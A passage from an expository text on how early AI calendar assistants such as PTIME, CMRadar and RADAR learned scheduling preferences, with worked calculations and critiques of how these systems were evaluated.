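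An informative option takes a place on the screen that a better one could have had. If PTIME shows Alice three options and includes one mainly to learn from her choice, she has only two serious candidates. This matters little if the first option is usually good enough for her, but it would be a nuisance if she had to reject all three and start again.

PLIANT's developers treated learning from users' choices as an active learning problem. Most work on active learning assumes a person who has agreed to label examples, so a program can simply pick the most informative ones, but a PTIME user is trying to arrange a meeting. The developers built a simulated user to compare several strategies for choosing which options to display. PLIANT learned preferences under various conditions, and the strategies differed in how they balanced what PLIANT learned against the user's immediate benefit. Weber and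 Pollack (2005), in *Simulating Users to Support the Design of Activity Management Systems*, describe that simulator as a direct precursor of their own.

With a fixed strategy, the program makes the same trade for every request, although requests differ a good deal in how much variety they allow. Entropy-driven selection, a refinement from 2007, first measures how varied the available schedules are. Entropy is a standard measure of variety. For instance, if eight schedules are spread evenly over four half-days, the entropy of the half-days is

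−4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits,

and if all eight fall on the same morning it is 0.

When the possible schedules vary widely, the program displays options that are very different from one another, so Alice's choice can reveal a broad preference, such as mornings over afternoons. When the schedules are all much alike, her choice can't reveal a broad preference, so the program selects options that bring out finer ones, such as ten o'clock over half past ten. In its developers' experiments, this balanced efficient learning and user satisfaction better than any fixed strategy they compared it with. Berry and colleagues were exploring the same measure of variety as a way to vary the display in PTIME.

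### Tests with simulated users

Because a programmer sets a simulated user's preferences, researchers can check whether a program has learned them correctly. A simulation can also answer thousands of requests, which would be too tedious for a person. Berry and colleagues used artificial settings to test whether their learner would converge on a given preference model if the feedback was consistent, and it did. This was a necessary check on the mathematics, but it could not show whether people give consistent feedback or whether their preferences have the form of a Choquet integral. The evidence from real users was much less clear.

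Weber and Pollack, at the University of Michigan, measured how long learning took for a different task. Meeting requests arrived with fixed times, and the program had to accept or reject each one on behalf of a simulated PTIME user, rather than having her choose from a menu. If an acceptable request clashed with an existing meeting, the program asked her what to do, but waited if she could not be interrupted.

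Each simulated user had three kinds of preference, all on four-point scales. For time preferences, Weber and Pollack divided the working week into 25 blocks, five a day, and gave each a value from 1 (most preferred) to 4 (least preferred). A meeting's importance value had to be at least as high as the value of its block. The other two preferences were whether the user liked her meetings clustered together or spread out, and how much notice she needed to prepare, from under half an hour to more than two hours. A request had to satisfy all three preferences, so an extremely important meeting could not make up for short notice. PTIME's scoring functions, by contrast, allowed trade-offs. Weber and Pollack planned to replace these requirements with a weighted sum.

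The learner was also much simpler than a ranking SVM. It used a limited form of hill-climbing, which means changing the best set of values found so far and keeping the change if the results improve. At the end of each simulated day, it received one of two kinds of feedback. One kind was a score, the number of decisions it had got right. The score didn't show which values were wrong, so the learner randomly raised, lowered or kept each one.

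The other kind of feedback identified which decisions were wrong. Weber and Pollack point out that a program could collect this without asking, by tracking which accepted meetings the user deleted and which rejected ones she added back. Restored meetings were more informative than deleted ones. If the program rejected a meeting for having only 40 minutes' notice and the user restored it, she must need less notice than the program required. The program could immediately lower its minimum and never raise it above the new value. But if she deleted a meeting the program had accepted, any or all of the three tests might have been too lenient. The program had no way to determine which, so it made random changes.

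Weber and Pollack tested both kinds of feedback with 20 simulated users, each of whom received 20 random requests a day. Feedback that identified the mistakes worked better throughout. With it, the program took less than 30 days to reduce its errors to 25 per cent of a day's requests, and about 500 days to match the user's preferences exactly. With scores alone, errors did not reach zero until around day 3,000.

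Weber and Pollack thought that 30 days was close to what real applications might tolerate. That seems generous, because 30 days at 20 requests a day is 600 decisions, and few office workers receive 20 meeting requests a day. Someone who received four a day would need 150 working days to make as many decisions. The 25 per cent figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. A request had to pass three tests, so a program that rejected everything might have been right quite often.

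However, the slowness was due more to this learner's method than to learning from choices in general. Its random changes wasted a lot of feedback. The program also compared its results on one day with its best results from an earlier day, when the requests had been different, so a worse set of values could score better by luck. A ranking SVM calculates the best weights directly from all the comparisons it has collected. The Michigan figures therefore can't be used to estimate how long PTIME would have taken to learn from a menu of options.

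The simulation made learning too easy in some ways. The program's values had the same form as the simulated user's, so a perfect match was possible, and the user corrected every mistake every day and never changed her mind. Weber and Pollack also note that a simulation can't show which kind of feedback real people would rather give.

Inferring *k* − 1 comparisons from one choice assumes that the user considered all *k* options and picked the best, as a consistent simulated user does. A real user may instead satisfice, reading down the list and taking the first acceptable option. If she takes the third of ten, she has rejected the first two but may never have looked at the last seven, yet the learner still records that she preferred her choice to all nine. If she takes the first, none of the nine comparisons is reliable. PTIME put its highest-scoring options at the top, so as its model improved,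 a satisficing user would take the first option more often.

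## How did CMU's calendar agent learn from scheduling decisions?

RADAR's calendar agent, CMRadar, was also meant to learn its user's preferences. PTIME learned from the user's choices among options it displayed, whereas CMRadar learned from ordinary scheduling decisions. These were which times a user proposed, which she turned down, and which existing meeting she moved to make room for a new one.

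### How CMRadar arranged a meeting

*CMRadar* (Modi, Veloso and colleagues, 2004) describes a working system that supported email exchange and negotiation between agents. Each user had an agent, and nobody had to publish a calendar. To arrange a meeting, Alice's agent sent Bob and Chris a short list of times. Their agents replied to each time, and Alice's agent either confirmed one that suited everybody or sent a new list. Some invitees might have no agent and answer for themselves. *Learning Others’ Calendars* (Leffert, 2006), an undergraduate thesis from the project, points out that frequent, wordy messages would annoy these people, so it helps to propose promising times first.

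The agent therefore had to decide for Alice which times to propose, which of other people's proposals to accept or decline, what to suggest instead, and which existing meeting to move when her calendar was full. The researchers called moving a meeting "bumping", which is a nuisance because the agents then have to find a new time for the bumped meeting. In *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*, Modi and Veloso study this kind of incremental scheduling, in which each agent has to satisfy its own constraints and agree with the others on a start time.

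Oh and Smith (2004), in *Learning user preferences in distributed calendar scheduling*, tried to learn a preference behind these decisions rather than predict each one separately. They represented the preference as a curve that gives each hour of the day a value between −1 and 1, where 0 is the least the user will tolerate when she negotiates with an equal. With this curve, the agent can propose Alice's best free hours and decline the ones below 0.

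The full paper, in Burke and Trick's *Practice and Theory of Automated Timetabling V* (2005), contrasts this with the Calendar Apprentice, which learned rules that suggested one time, or the closest free slot if that time was taken. If Alice likes eleven o'clock but hates noon, that slot may be the wrong one, whereas a curve lets the agent compare all her free hours.

### Counting votes for each hour

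The learner had access to Alice's calendar, the requests she sent and received, her replies, and the times that the participants finally confirmed. It also knew everyone's rank in the organisation. Oh and Smith turned this record into votes for and against each hour, and gave some votes less weight because something other than Alice's taste might explain them:

- Each time Alice proposes an hour, it gains 1 − *d* votes, where *d* is the share of her calendar that is already full.
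- Each time the participants confirm a meeting at an hour, it also gains 1 − *d* votes, but the program keeps a separate count for each rank of initiator.
- Each time Alice refuses an hour when she is free, it receives one full vote against it.

If 15 of the 60 hours in Alice's working week are full when she proposes ten o'clock, that time gains 0.75 of a vote. If 45 hours are full, it gains only 0.25, because her favourite hours have probably been taken and she may be proposing ten only because it is still free.

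Rank matters because Oh and Smith assumed that everyone negotiated in a way that favoured senior people. In their simulation, an attendee *a* judged a time *t* proposed by an initiator *i* by the combined value

*W*ᵢ × Prefᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *W*ᵢ) × Prefₐ(*t*), where *W*ᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*R*ᵢ − *R*ₐ) / (*R*max − *R*min)

and *R* stands for rank. Two people of equal rank count equally. But when someone at the top of the organisation proposes a time to someone at the bottom, *W*ᵢ is 1 and the subordinate's own preference counts for nothing. The time they agree on is then hardly evidence of what the subordinate likes. The learner accordingly gave full weight to confirmed meetings whose initiator was at or below the user's rank, and progressively less as the initiator's rank rose above hers.

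After merging the counts for different ranks, the program calculated a total for each hour,

*w*₁ × proposed + *w*₂ × confirmed − *w*₃ × refused,

with fixed weights for the three kinds of vote. It then averaged each hour with its neighbours, so that nearer hours counted more, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1. Averaging helps when examples are scarce, because an hour without any votes takes its value from the hours around it. It assumes, however, that preferences change gradually through the day. Some of the people SRI interviewed had sharp limits, such as no late meetings on carpool days, and averaging would blur a limit like that.

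### Four simulated colleagues

Oh and Smith tested the method on a simulated organisation with one manager (A), one person below her (B), and two at the bottom (C1 and C2). A CMRadar agent represented each person, with a preference curve set by the researchers. One configuration used simple curves, such as a preference for mornings or a strict requirement for afternoons, and the other used random curves.

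For training, the agents scheduled 60 randomly generated meetings over two weeks, 50 of them in the first week so that some decisions would involve crowded calendars. Each meeting had two, three or four participants. If those sizes were equally common, each learner had about 45 meetings to learn from, including about 15 that its own user initiated.

For the test, the researchers replaced one user's true curve with the learned one, left the other three users' curves unchanged, and had the agents schedule 20 new meetings in an empty week. They scored the resulting calendar by averaging the user's true curve values for the hours of her meetings. They repeated the procedure ten times and also tried random curves in place of the learned ones.

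| User | Simple: true curve | Simple: learned | Simple: random | Complex: true curve | Complex: learned | Complex: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.200 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.647 |
| C1 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.720 | 0.607 | 0.602 | 0.510 |
| C2 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.726 | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.501 |

The learned curves did nearly as well as the true ones, and better than the random ones for every user. The manager's result is the clearest because her curve most influenced when meetings took place. With complex preferences, learning closed nearly 90 per cent of the performance gap between a random curve and her true one.

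The abstract calls each learned model "statistically indistinguishable" from the true model. This is a little too strong, because for A the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in both configurations. With complex preferences, the learned curve did worse than the true one. Oh and Smith put the shortfall at no more than 4 per cent of the true score, but they calculated this from the width of the interval, 0.035. The interval runs from 0.017 to 0.052, so the shortfall could be as much as 6 per cent, which is still small.

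With simple preferences, A's learned curve did slightly better than her true one. Oh and Smith explain that the learned curve was stricter than her real preferences and so pushed the negotiation harder towards the hours she liked. An inaccurate curve can therefore score well if it exaggerates in the right direction. The score is also a weak test for C1 and C2, because their preferences had less effect on the outcome whether or not the program had learned them. Since the test calendars were never more than a third full, a curve could also do well by identifying a user's best hours, even if it was quite wrong about the rest.

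A random curve is also a weak baseline. Scheduling A's meetings with B's curve, or with the average of all four, would have been more informative. If those had done as well as A's own learned curve, the program would have learned something about the office rather than about A. The simulated users had different curves, so there was something personal to learn, but the published comparison does not separate it from what the users had in common.

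### Learning which meeting to move

In *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, Oh and Smith (2005) present the time-of-day experiment as the lower level of a two-level method. At this level, the program learns how much the user likes different values of a single feature, such as the hour or the people attending. At the upper level, it learns how the user chooses between whole options that differ in several features.

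PTIME's ranking SVM learned a formula that scored each option separately, then ranked the options by score. Oh and Smith instead used a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It takes a pair of options, described by the values learned at the lower level, and predicts whether the user prefers the first to the second. It can also consider outside circumstances, such as an emergency or severe weather. Because it needs no scoring formula specified in advance, the method can in principle represent a user who normally protects her budget review but readily moves it in an emergency.

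This freedom can lead to inconsistent judgments. A program that compares scores cannot prefer the chat to the seminar and also the seminar to the chat, but a classifier can. Oh and Smith therefore included every training pair twice, once in each order, to teach the classifier that swapping the options reverses the answer. Even then, it might judge the review more important than the seminar, the seminar more important than the chat, and the chat more important than the review. Which meeting the agent moves could then depend on the order in which it makes the comparisons.

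The second experiment applied the method to bumping. Suppose Alice has a budget review, a seminar and a chat with Chris in her calendar when her boss asks for a meeting, and she moves the chat to make room. The learner assumes that the chat matters less to her than the new meeting, the budget review or the seminar. This one decision produces three comparisons, or six training examples once the program adds the reversed pairs. In general, a calendar of *m* meetings produces *m* comparisons. Alice does not have to answer any questions, because the program works out what else she could have done.

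Oh and Smith simulated both the calendars and the user. They assumed that the program had already learned the values of the individual features, and tried five kinds of classifier, with a random one as a baseline. They tested them on 35 bumping decisions. With five graded features, the performance of all the classifiers began to level off after about ten training decisions. A support vector machine and one form of Bayesian classifier did best, misclassifying fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. Decision trees, which the Calendar Apprentice had used, got about 20 per cent wrong.

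After 10 to 15 decisions, with up to ten features, the two best classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate at picking the exact meeting that the simulated user would have moved. Their accuracy rose above 95 per cent when Oh and Smith also counted near misses, where the chosen meeting was almost as movable as the right one. The support vector machine was the best overall, since the Bayesian classifier got worse quickly as the number of features grew.

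Each of the ten to 15 examples is a decision about a whole calendar, so it can supply several comparisons. If the calendar held ten meetings, 15 decisions would supply 150 comparisons. The test set was so small that one decision could change the result by almost three percentage points.

The more serious limitation is that the simulated user always decided by a weighted sum of the features. The classifier's advantage was that it did not require a weighted sum, so the experiment never tested what was new about it. The experiment showed that the classifier could recover a simple rule, which a linear score could also have represented.

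The simulation also treated a calendar as a set of meetings without times. In a real week, if Alice's boss can only come at ten on Tuesday, she has to move whatever she already has then. The learner would record that she cares less about that meeting than about everything else in her calendar, although her choice is no evidence of this. She may also move an important meeting because its participants are easy to reschedule.

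More recent work suggests that the problem is harder in richer settings. *CalConflictBench*, a benchmark introduced in *PEARL* (2026), tests whether agents built on language models can infer a user's preferences from a year of calendar conflicts, presented one round at a time. One model, Qwen-3-30B-Think, had an average error rate of 35 per cent. The tasks differ too much to compare this rate directly with Oh and Smith's figures, but it is a reason not to expect 90 per cent accuracy from 15 decisions in a real office.

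### Negotiation histories and menu choices as evidence

CMRadar's learner could use refusals, which PTIME's learner discarded. In a negotiation, Alice could also propose any hour, including one a program would never have offered, and the order of a list did not influence her choice.

A negotiation is a bargain among several people, so the times a person proposes or accepts may not be the ones she prefers. Alice may propose two o'clock because Bob teaches in the mornings, accept nine because her boss asked for it, and refuse four, even though she is free then, because she has a report to finish. The discounts for rank and for a crowded calendar allow for some of this, but only on average. They don't show why she proposed two o'clock to Bob, so if she meets him often, the program may learn a preference for early afternoons that she doesn't have.

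Leffert's thesis offers a partial remedy, though he designed it for another purpose. His program estimates what is in other people's calendars from their replies. In one of his experiments, a person with nothing scheduled says yes to a proposal 80 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for someone with a class, 10 per cent for a conference and 5 per cent for a seminar. If the program starts by considering all four equally likely, one yes from Bob raises the probability that he is free from 25 per cent to

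0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 64 per cent,

and a second yes for the same slot raises it to 86 per cent. In simulation, Leffert used these estimates to choose better times to propose, and the agents needed fewer messages to agree. The same estimates could in principle help a preference learner, which could discount Alice's afternoon proposals to Bob if it was fairly sure that his mornings were full.

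Planning ahead is harder to correct for. Oh and Smith acknowledged in their 2005 paper that a person may save a favourite slot for an important meeting she has not scheduled yet, but they assumed that users always take what looks best at the moment. If Alice saves ten o'clock, she will decline requests for it while it is free, and the program will count a full vote against her favourite hour each time.

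PTIME searches the calendars before Alice chooses from its menu. If Bob can attend at both ten and two, his availability does not explain why she picks two. PTIME also has an exact record of the alternatives it displayed. In Oh and Smith's bumping experiment, the program generated the alternatives afterwards, and a real user might never have considered them. A menu is therefore better suited to learning how someone trades one thing off against another.

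But the menu also influences what Alice chooses. She can't pick an hour that PTIME left out, and if she takes the first acceptable time she sees, her choice tends to confirm PTIME's existing ranking.

CMRadar could also end up learning from its own decisions if it took over more of the work. Once Alice's agent proposes times and answers requests without her, the negotiation history records the agent's decisions, which come from the curve it has already learned. To keep learning about Alice, the agent would need her corrections or have to leave some of the scheduling to her. Oh and Smith planned to add an interface for user feedback, and noted that the agent would then also have to learn when to interrupt users.

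Oh and Smith simulated the users in both of their experiments, and Leffert did the same, so none of these experiments used real people's own calendars. People did use CMRadar to schedule a conference in RADAR's later trials, but the researchers set the task and the meetings were somebody else's. SRI went further by putting PTIME into use. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006) reports on practical experience with that deployment, in which PTIME had to fit a user's real environment and normal way of working.

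## Did PTIME's learning show up when people used it?

People who tried PTIME were satisfied with it, but its developers could not show that learning was the reason. Their evidence came mainly from the CALO Test, an annual examination in which an evaluator compared the program with a copy that had not learned, and from their own user studies, which they summarised in 2007.

### A week of use, then an examination

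Under a DARPA notice reprinted in SAM Daily (2003), SRI and Carnegie Mellon would prepare and run the evaluations of their own systems. An independent evaluator would help them plan the evaluations, then monitor and validate the results.

In the project's second, third and fourth years, PTIME's test began with question templates written by the evaluator, about 60 of which concerned time management. One involved ranking several times for a meeting by how well they suited it, given the schedules and locations of the expected attendees. The PTIME team saw the templates in advance and developed the program with them in mind. Each template had an agreed interpretation and an agreed way to produce the ablated copy by removing whatever CALO had learned.

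A group of SRI employees then used CALO for a week. They did their regular work in a dedicated location away from their usual desks, with guidance about what to include, such as scheduling and attending a certain number of meetings. The organisers told them that they were testing CALO, not the employees' work, and warned them to expect bugs.

Afterwards the evaluator chose some of the templates and filled in each one three ways with material from the week. For PTIME, the evaluator chose nine templates in the second year and two more in the third. In one version of the ranking question, the times were 7 am, 10 am, 10.30 am, 3 pm and 8 pm. Both copies of the program answered, and the evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 4.

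Much of the test's design was sound. The ablation isolated the effect of learning, as it did in RADAR's test. The team could prepare for a kind of question but not for the particular meetings, and the evaluator documented the scoring procedure for each template before the test. The problems were mostly with the questions and the points.

### Points for knowing very little

For the ranking question, the evaluator appointed an arbitrator, who could look at everyone's calendars and preferences and ask any participant for more information, such as how important the meeting was. The arbitrator then decided the correct order. A program compared that order with PTIME's by means of Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. It takes every pair of items and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders:

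tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. To fit the scale of 0 to 4, the evaluator used

Score = (tau + 1) × 2.

Suppose the arbitrator ranked five meeting times in the order 10, 10.30, 3 pm, 7 am, 8 pm, and PTIME ranked them 10.30, 10, 3 pm, 8 pm, 7 am. Of the ten possible pairs, PTIME reversed two (10 with 10.30, and 7 am with 8 pm), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and the score is 3.2.

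PTIME's developers later pointed out that an answer with no correlation to the correct one still earned 2 points out of 4. They concluded that the version without learning always scored at least 2, but this is true only on average. A program that ranked five possible times at random would score below 2 about 41 per cent of the time. Still, because guessing earns half marks on average, learning has less room to make a difference.

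The times in the example narrow that room further. A program with no information about anyone at SRI, only a rule that office workers prefer to meet during the day, would rank the three daytime slots above 7 am and 8 pm. If the arbitrator agrees, that settles six of the ten pairs correctly. Guessing the other four would get two more right on average, for a total of eight and a score of 3.2. Perfect knowledge of the participants' tastes could add only 0.8 to that. And if the learning copy had picked up the office-hours rule while the ablated copy lacked it, the learning copy could gain more than a point without learning anything about a particular person.

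The ranking question also had little to do with any one person's preferences. The evaluator asked for the best time for all the invitees together, which the developers call a global perspective, and a program could answer that fairly well by reading calendars. This was a legitimate test of an assistant that arranges meetings, but it could not establish whether PTIME had learned how one user's preferences differ from another's.

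Questions with two possible answers had another fault. Suppose the ablated copy always answered A, and A was equally likely to be right or wrong in each of the three instances. The chance that it would be right in exactly two is

3 × (½)² × ½ = 3/8,

and it would then score 2.67 out of 4, or 67 per cent. PTIME's developers note that this was above the target for the version *with* learning on such a question. Since there is also a 1/8 chance that A is right all three times, a copy that always gave the same answer would beat the learning version's target half the time.

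Three instances are too few to compare the two versions on any one question. If both guessed independently, each with an even chance of being right, they would tie with probability 20/64, and the learning version would come out ahead with probability 22/64, or about a third of the time. Combining nine or eleven questions helps, but 27 or 33 instances are still not many, especially when guessing would get some of them right half the time.

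### Other reasons for a high or low score

The developers also questioned what the scores meant. The evaluator chose a mix of easy and hard questions, judging difficulty by what a human office assistant would find hard, which can be quite different from what is hard for a program. Some correct answers were determined by asking participants after the event what they had wanted and then making a partly subjective decision. To keep this manageable, the evaluator only had to find the best of the listed answers, not determine whether PTIME had found its user the best possible schedule.

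A low score could also result from problems outside PTIME's learning algorithm. Other parts of CALO sometimes used so much memory that the whole system slowed down, and participants who give up on a slow program provide no training examples. The developers concluded that architecture, debugging and usability mattered as much to a good score as the learning algorithms.

The participants were not a neutral sample either. For legal reasons they all came from SRI, and knowing that the project's sponsor had sent monitors may have changed how they behaved. The developers acknowledge that the week was more a data-gathering exercise than a proper user study, though both the evaluator and the sponsor's monitors accepted the results as valid.

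A week is also a short time to learn scheduling preferences. *Calendar.help* (2017) reports that 178 users of a later, email-based scheduling assistant scheduled an average of 2.1 meetings a week through it. If that pace is typical, a PTIME user choosing from ten options each time would make only about two decisions in a week, yielding about 19 pairwise comparisons with which to adjust 28 coefficients. The guidance given to CALO's participants presumably led them to schedule more meetings than that, but some may have been meetings that nobody cared much about.

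### The 2007 studies

The SRI team's own studies addressed PTIME more directly. Berry and colleagues tested whether the learner would recover a known set of preferences, whether the preferences users stated in the panels matched their "true" ones, and how well the learner did with real people's choices. They also tested whether the search for schedules was good and fast enough, and how the whole system performed in real situations. They report the answers in a few paragraphs, without figures or the number of participants.

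The learner passed the first test, which used artificial feedback, but there was too little data to judge how it did with real people. Users' stated preferences correlated only weakly with their "true" ones, and the studies did not show that a model filled in from a user's own statements was better than one filled in at random. This last result matters because the panels were supposed to give PTIME a useful start before it had any choices to learn from. The panels may still have been useful, since a small study can miss a real difference and the team could measure true preferences only approximately.

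Berry and colleagues measured how closely the learned ranking of schedules matched the right one with Spearman's ρ, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The match was inexact, but they claim that the refined model became good at suggesting the schedules people liked most.

These two findings are compatible. A model that always put a user's favourite of ten schedules first and listed the other nine in random order would have an average ρ of only about 0.27, although the user would get her first choice every time. A low ρ therefore matters less for a program whose main task is to offer a good meeting time. It would matter more if the favourite became unavailable and the program had to pick the user's second choice.

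However, the same paper concludes that the studies did not show the learner converging on a user's true model in practical settings. The improvement in top suggestions is promising, but a proper comparison with an unlearned model would be needed to show how much it helped real users.

### Why satisfied users did not settle the matter

Users liked PTIME's behaviour. They found its options reasonable from the first use and trusted it more over time. PTIME's learning could explain the growing trust, but so could users getting used to the program, finding out what it could do, and no longer running into early bugs.

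Berry and colleagues, who developed PTIME, found that in typical use even a poor set of coefficients in its preference model did not make users less satisfied. Users' satisfaction therefore can't show that PTIME learned their preferences well.

Much of PTIME's usefulness did not depend on the preference model. Alice would probably have been grateful for the search through several calendars even if PTIME had listed the options in an arbitrary order.

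The studies also found that one of the first three options was usually acceptable. That sounds like a success for the model, but it depends on how many of the options were acceptable in the first place. Suppose a user would be happy with four of the ten. If PTIME listed them at random, the chance that none of the first three was acceptable would be

6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6,

so she would find an acceptable one among the first three 83 per cent of the time. With five acceptable options the figure rises to 92 per cent. Without knowing how a random order would have performed, nobody can tell how much the coefficients contributed.

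Berry and colleagues concluded that learning had limited scope to improve PTIME's performance. If Alice already finds a good time in third place, better coefficients can usually only move it to first place and save her from reading two lines. Learning could help more with over-constrained requests, where good options are scarce and the trade-offs are personal, but an office worker may not make many of these. Suppose that Alice makes two requests a week, that one request in five is over-constrained, and that learning improves the outcome for half of those. She would benefit about once every five weeks, so a one-week trial would usually miss the benefit.

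The team could have isolated the effect of learning by giving users two lists for the same request, one ordered by the learned coefficients and one by the default, without saying which was which. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports such a comparison for a newer type of assistant that offers help without being asked. The researchers prepared 40 descriptions of everyday situations, including work and leisure, each with a personalised and a non-personalised response in random order. Participants preferred the personalised response in 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected if personalisation made no difference.

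Even this would not fully answer the question about PTIME. People were judging stories, which is easier than living with an assistant's decisions. A personalised response can also win because it is better for nearly everyone. Showing Alice both her own list and the one PTIME had learned for Daniel would test whether the program had learned something about her in particular. The 2026 study similarly suggests that learning from many people at once can identify the ways in which preferences commonly vary, but that a program has to adapt to an individual to learn what she prefers.

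### Taking the first option that will do

Users may also have given PTIME misleading examples to learn from. Berry and colleagues suspected that the participants in their studies had satisficed, taking the first acceptable option. They cite an earlier study of group calendars at Sun Microsystems, which found that people often schedule this way. This is sensible, since finding the best time instead of a good one is seldom worth several minutes of reading.

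A satisficing user's choices can mislead the learner, though, because they reflect the order of the list as well as her tastes. Suppose Alice prefers eleven o'clock to nine but would accept either, and PTIME wrongly scores nine slightly higher. It lists nine first, and she takes it without reading on. The learner wrongly records that she prefers nine to eleven, and widens the gap between their scores if it was less than the required margin. Next week nine is at the top again. If she takes it five times and then chooses eleven on a day when she has time to read the whole list, the learner has five mistaken comparisons and one correct one.

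A user may never be bothered that PTIME has the wrong model of her preferences. If nine o'clock is acceptable to her and she gets it quickly, she reports that she is satisfied. PTIME's top suggestion would also match her choice nearly every time, so the model would score very well on predicting her choices despite being wrong about her preferences.

Satisficing also undermines PTIME's practice of including some options that differed in kind from the ones it scored highest. If PTIME put these different options lower on the list, a user who stopped at the first or second line would never see them, so they could not help correct a mistaken model.

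A more cautious learner could compare the user's choice only with the options listed above it, on the assumption that she had read those and passed over them. If she took the third of ten, it would record two comparisons instead of nine. These comparisons would be more reliable but far fewer, and there would be none if she took the first option. The program would therefore learn least from the users it already served well. It could avoid this by occasionally varying the order, though this would sometimes put a worse option at the top.

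If Alice only wants an acceptable time with little effort, a model that reliably finds one is good enough. Berry and colleagues thought a model faithful to her preferences was still worth having, because a user who consistently found PTIME's first option acceptable might eventually let it make some decisions without her. But its mistakes about her preferences would then be hardest to notice, because she would no longer be looking through a menu of alternatives, where she could catch a bad suggestion.

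### Reminders and usefulness

PTIME's developers could also adapt reminders to individuals. In *Effective Interaction Strategies for Adaptive Reminding*, Weber and Pollack discuss how to build a system that successfully alerts a user to her daily tasks while adapting the features of its reminders to her preferences. They give an assistant such as CALO as one of two main examples of where the system would be useful.

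Menu choices are a poor model for a program that learns how someone likes to be reminded, because reminders arrive one at a time. If Alice dismisses a reminder that appears ten minutes before a meeting, she may have wanted it half an hour earlier, or by email, or not at all. She has not compared it with any alternative. The program would have to try different reminders on different days, when how busy she was and how much each meeting mattered would also differ.

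Weber and Yorke-Smith, in *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, went back to the intended users to find out what kinds of help interested them, how they scheduled meetings and how they liked to receive reminders. The findings led to a redesign of the calendar tool. One of their lessons is that developers should not leave simple problems unsolved just because the solutions need no complex AI. They also emphasise that usability matters if people are to adopt a tool widely and keep using it.

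That advice makes good sense for a product, but it makes the learning harder to evaluate. If a redesign adds a convenient reminder and fixes a confusing panel while the program is learning, users may well become happier for reasons unrelated to the learning.

The same difficulty applies to the later evaluation in *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011), which examined how useful people perceived the system to be. By then PTIME handled emailed meeting requests, reserved venues, connected to commercial calendar software, and worked with invitees who did not have PTIME. Perceived usefulness is a reasonable measure of the system as a whole, since people will not use a program they consider useless, but it covers all these functions together. Only a comparison that varied the learning alone could show what it contributed.

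### From the test room to the office

PTIME needed regular users to supply training data, but few people would rely on an unfinished program for their own meetings. In *Evaluating user-adaptive systems*, Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) describe this as a tension between needing adequate data and lacking a fully functional, deployed system to collect it with. The CALO Test avoided this problem by providing participants, a place and a week of activity, but it removed the ordinary circumstances in which people's preferences matter to them.

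PTIME also had to meet other requirements in real use. Office workers already had calendars that their colleagues could see. If PTIME made them keep a second one, the two would soon disagree, and PTIME would search for free time in an incomplete calendar. The team therefore connected PTIME to existing calendar software and kept its demands on the user low. PTIME also had to handle invitees who would never install it. This work didn't improve the learning algorithm itself, but the algorithm would have had little data to learn from without it.

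SRI seems to have got further with Emma, which the same team built to work with commercial calendar tools. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2008) report in *Emma* that it was in deployment at SRI. Such a deployment can provide data on users' choices about real meetings over months instead of days, but measuring how much the learning helps still requires a comparison with a version without learning.

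In his retrospective, Yorke-Smith writes that the project's evaluation focused almost exclusively on the technology and too little on whether it was useful and usable. The researchers did not realise at the start how robust the program would have to be before anyone could evaluate it properly. He argues that tests in real use are necessary when a controlled setting cannot reproduce what affects people's behaviour, but warns that they add a good deal to the cost of development. He also cautions against judging one component by the performance of the whole system, or the whole system by the performance of one component.

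Work from CALO did reach the public. Yorke-Smith (2012), in *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems*, mentions that the project led to Siri, a spin-out company that Apple acquired in 2010. Tempo, a smart calendar app, was closer to PTIME in purpose. The press described it in 2013 as having a "Siri pedigree", which connects it with the research at SRI but does not establish that it used PTIME's preference learner. Salesforce, a business software company, bought Tempo in 2015, and the app shut down.

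## How did RADAR find and order the tasks in a user's email?

Suppose Alice maintains her department's website and receives an email: "Please change John Doe's phone number on the website to 555-1212. Thanks, Martha." If RADAR handled this perfectly, a new task would appear on Alice's list. She would click on it, see the right form with the new number already filled in, and press Submit.

Freed and colleagues divide the processing of an email into preprocessing, annotation, classification and extraction. Preprocessing reduces words to their stems, so that "change", "changed" and "changing" count as one word. It also removes words such as "the" that appear in nearly every message. Annotation marks parts of the text that later steps may need. One annotator finds expressions of time and converts them to dates, so "next week" becomes a particular week. Another recognises the names of rooms. In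 Martha's message, the two names and the phone number are worth marking. Classification then determines which types of task the message contains, and extraction picks out the details for the form.

### Recognising a task

RADAR's developers fixed the possible types of task in advance. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues describe a version with eight types in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces* (2009). RADAR could therefore learn how people word a request for a website correction, but it could not identify a type of task in a user's job that was outside this list.

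The program treated each type as a separate yes-or-no question and answered it with logistic regression, a method that converts evidence into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*·*x*.

Here *x* lists the features of the message, such as which words it contains, *w* holds a weight for each feature, and *b* is a starting value. Suppose for website corrections *b* is −3.5 and the weights are 2 for "phone", 1.5 for "change" and 1.5 for "website". Martha's message contains all three words, so *s* is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If Chris writes "phone me", *s* is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18.

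RADAR used a regularized form of the method, which penalizes large weights during training, much as PTIME's ranking SVM did. If "Martha" appears in just one training message, and that message is a website request, the program could fit the example by giving her name a large weight. The penalty makes the program more likely to rely on words that recur in many such requests.

RADAR combined the results of separate classifiers for a message's body, headers and links. A subject line can help when the body is only "same again for Bob, please". RADAR also had a store of general knowledge, including the fact that a peanut is a food people may be allergic to, which could help it connect a message about peanuts with the catering.

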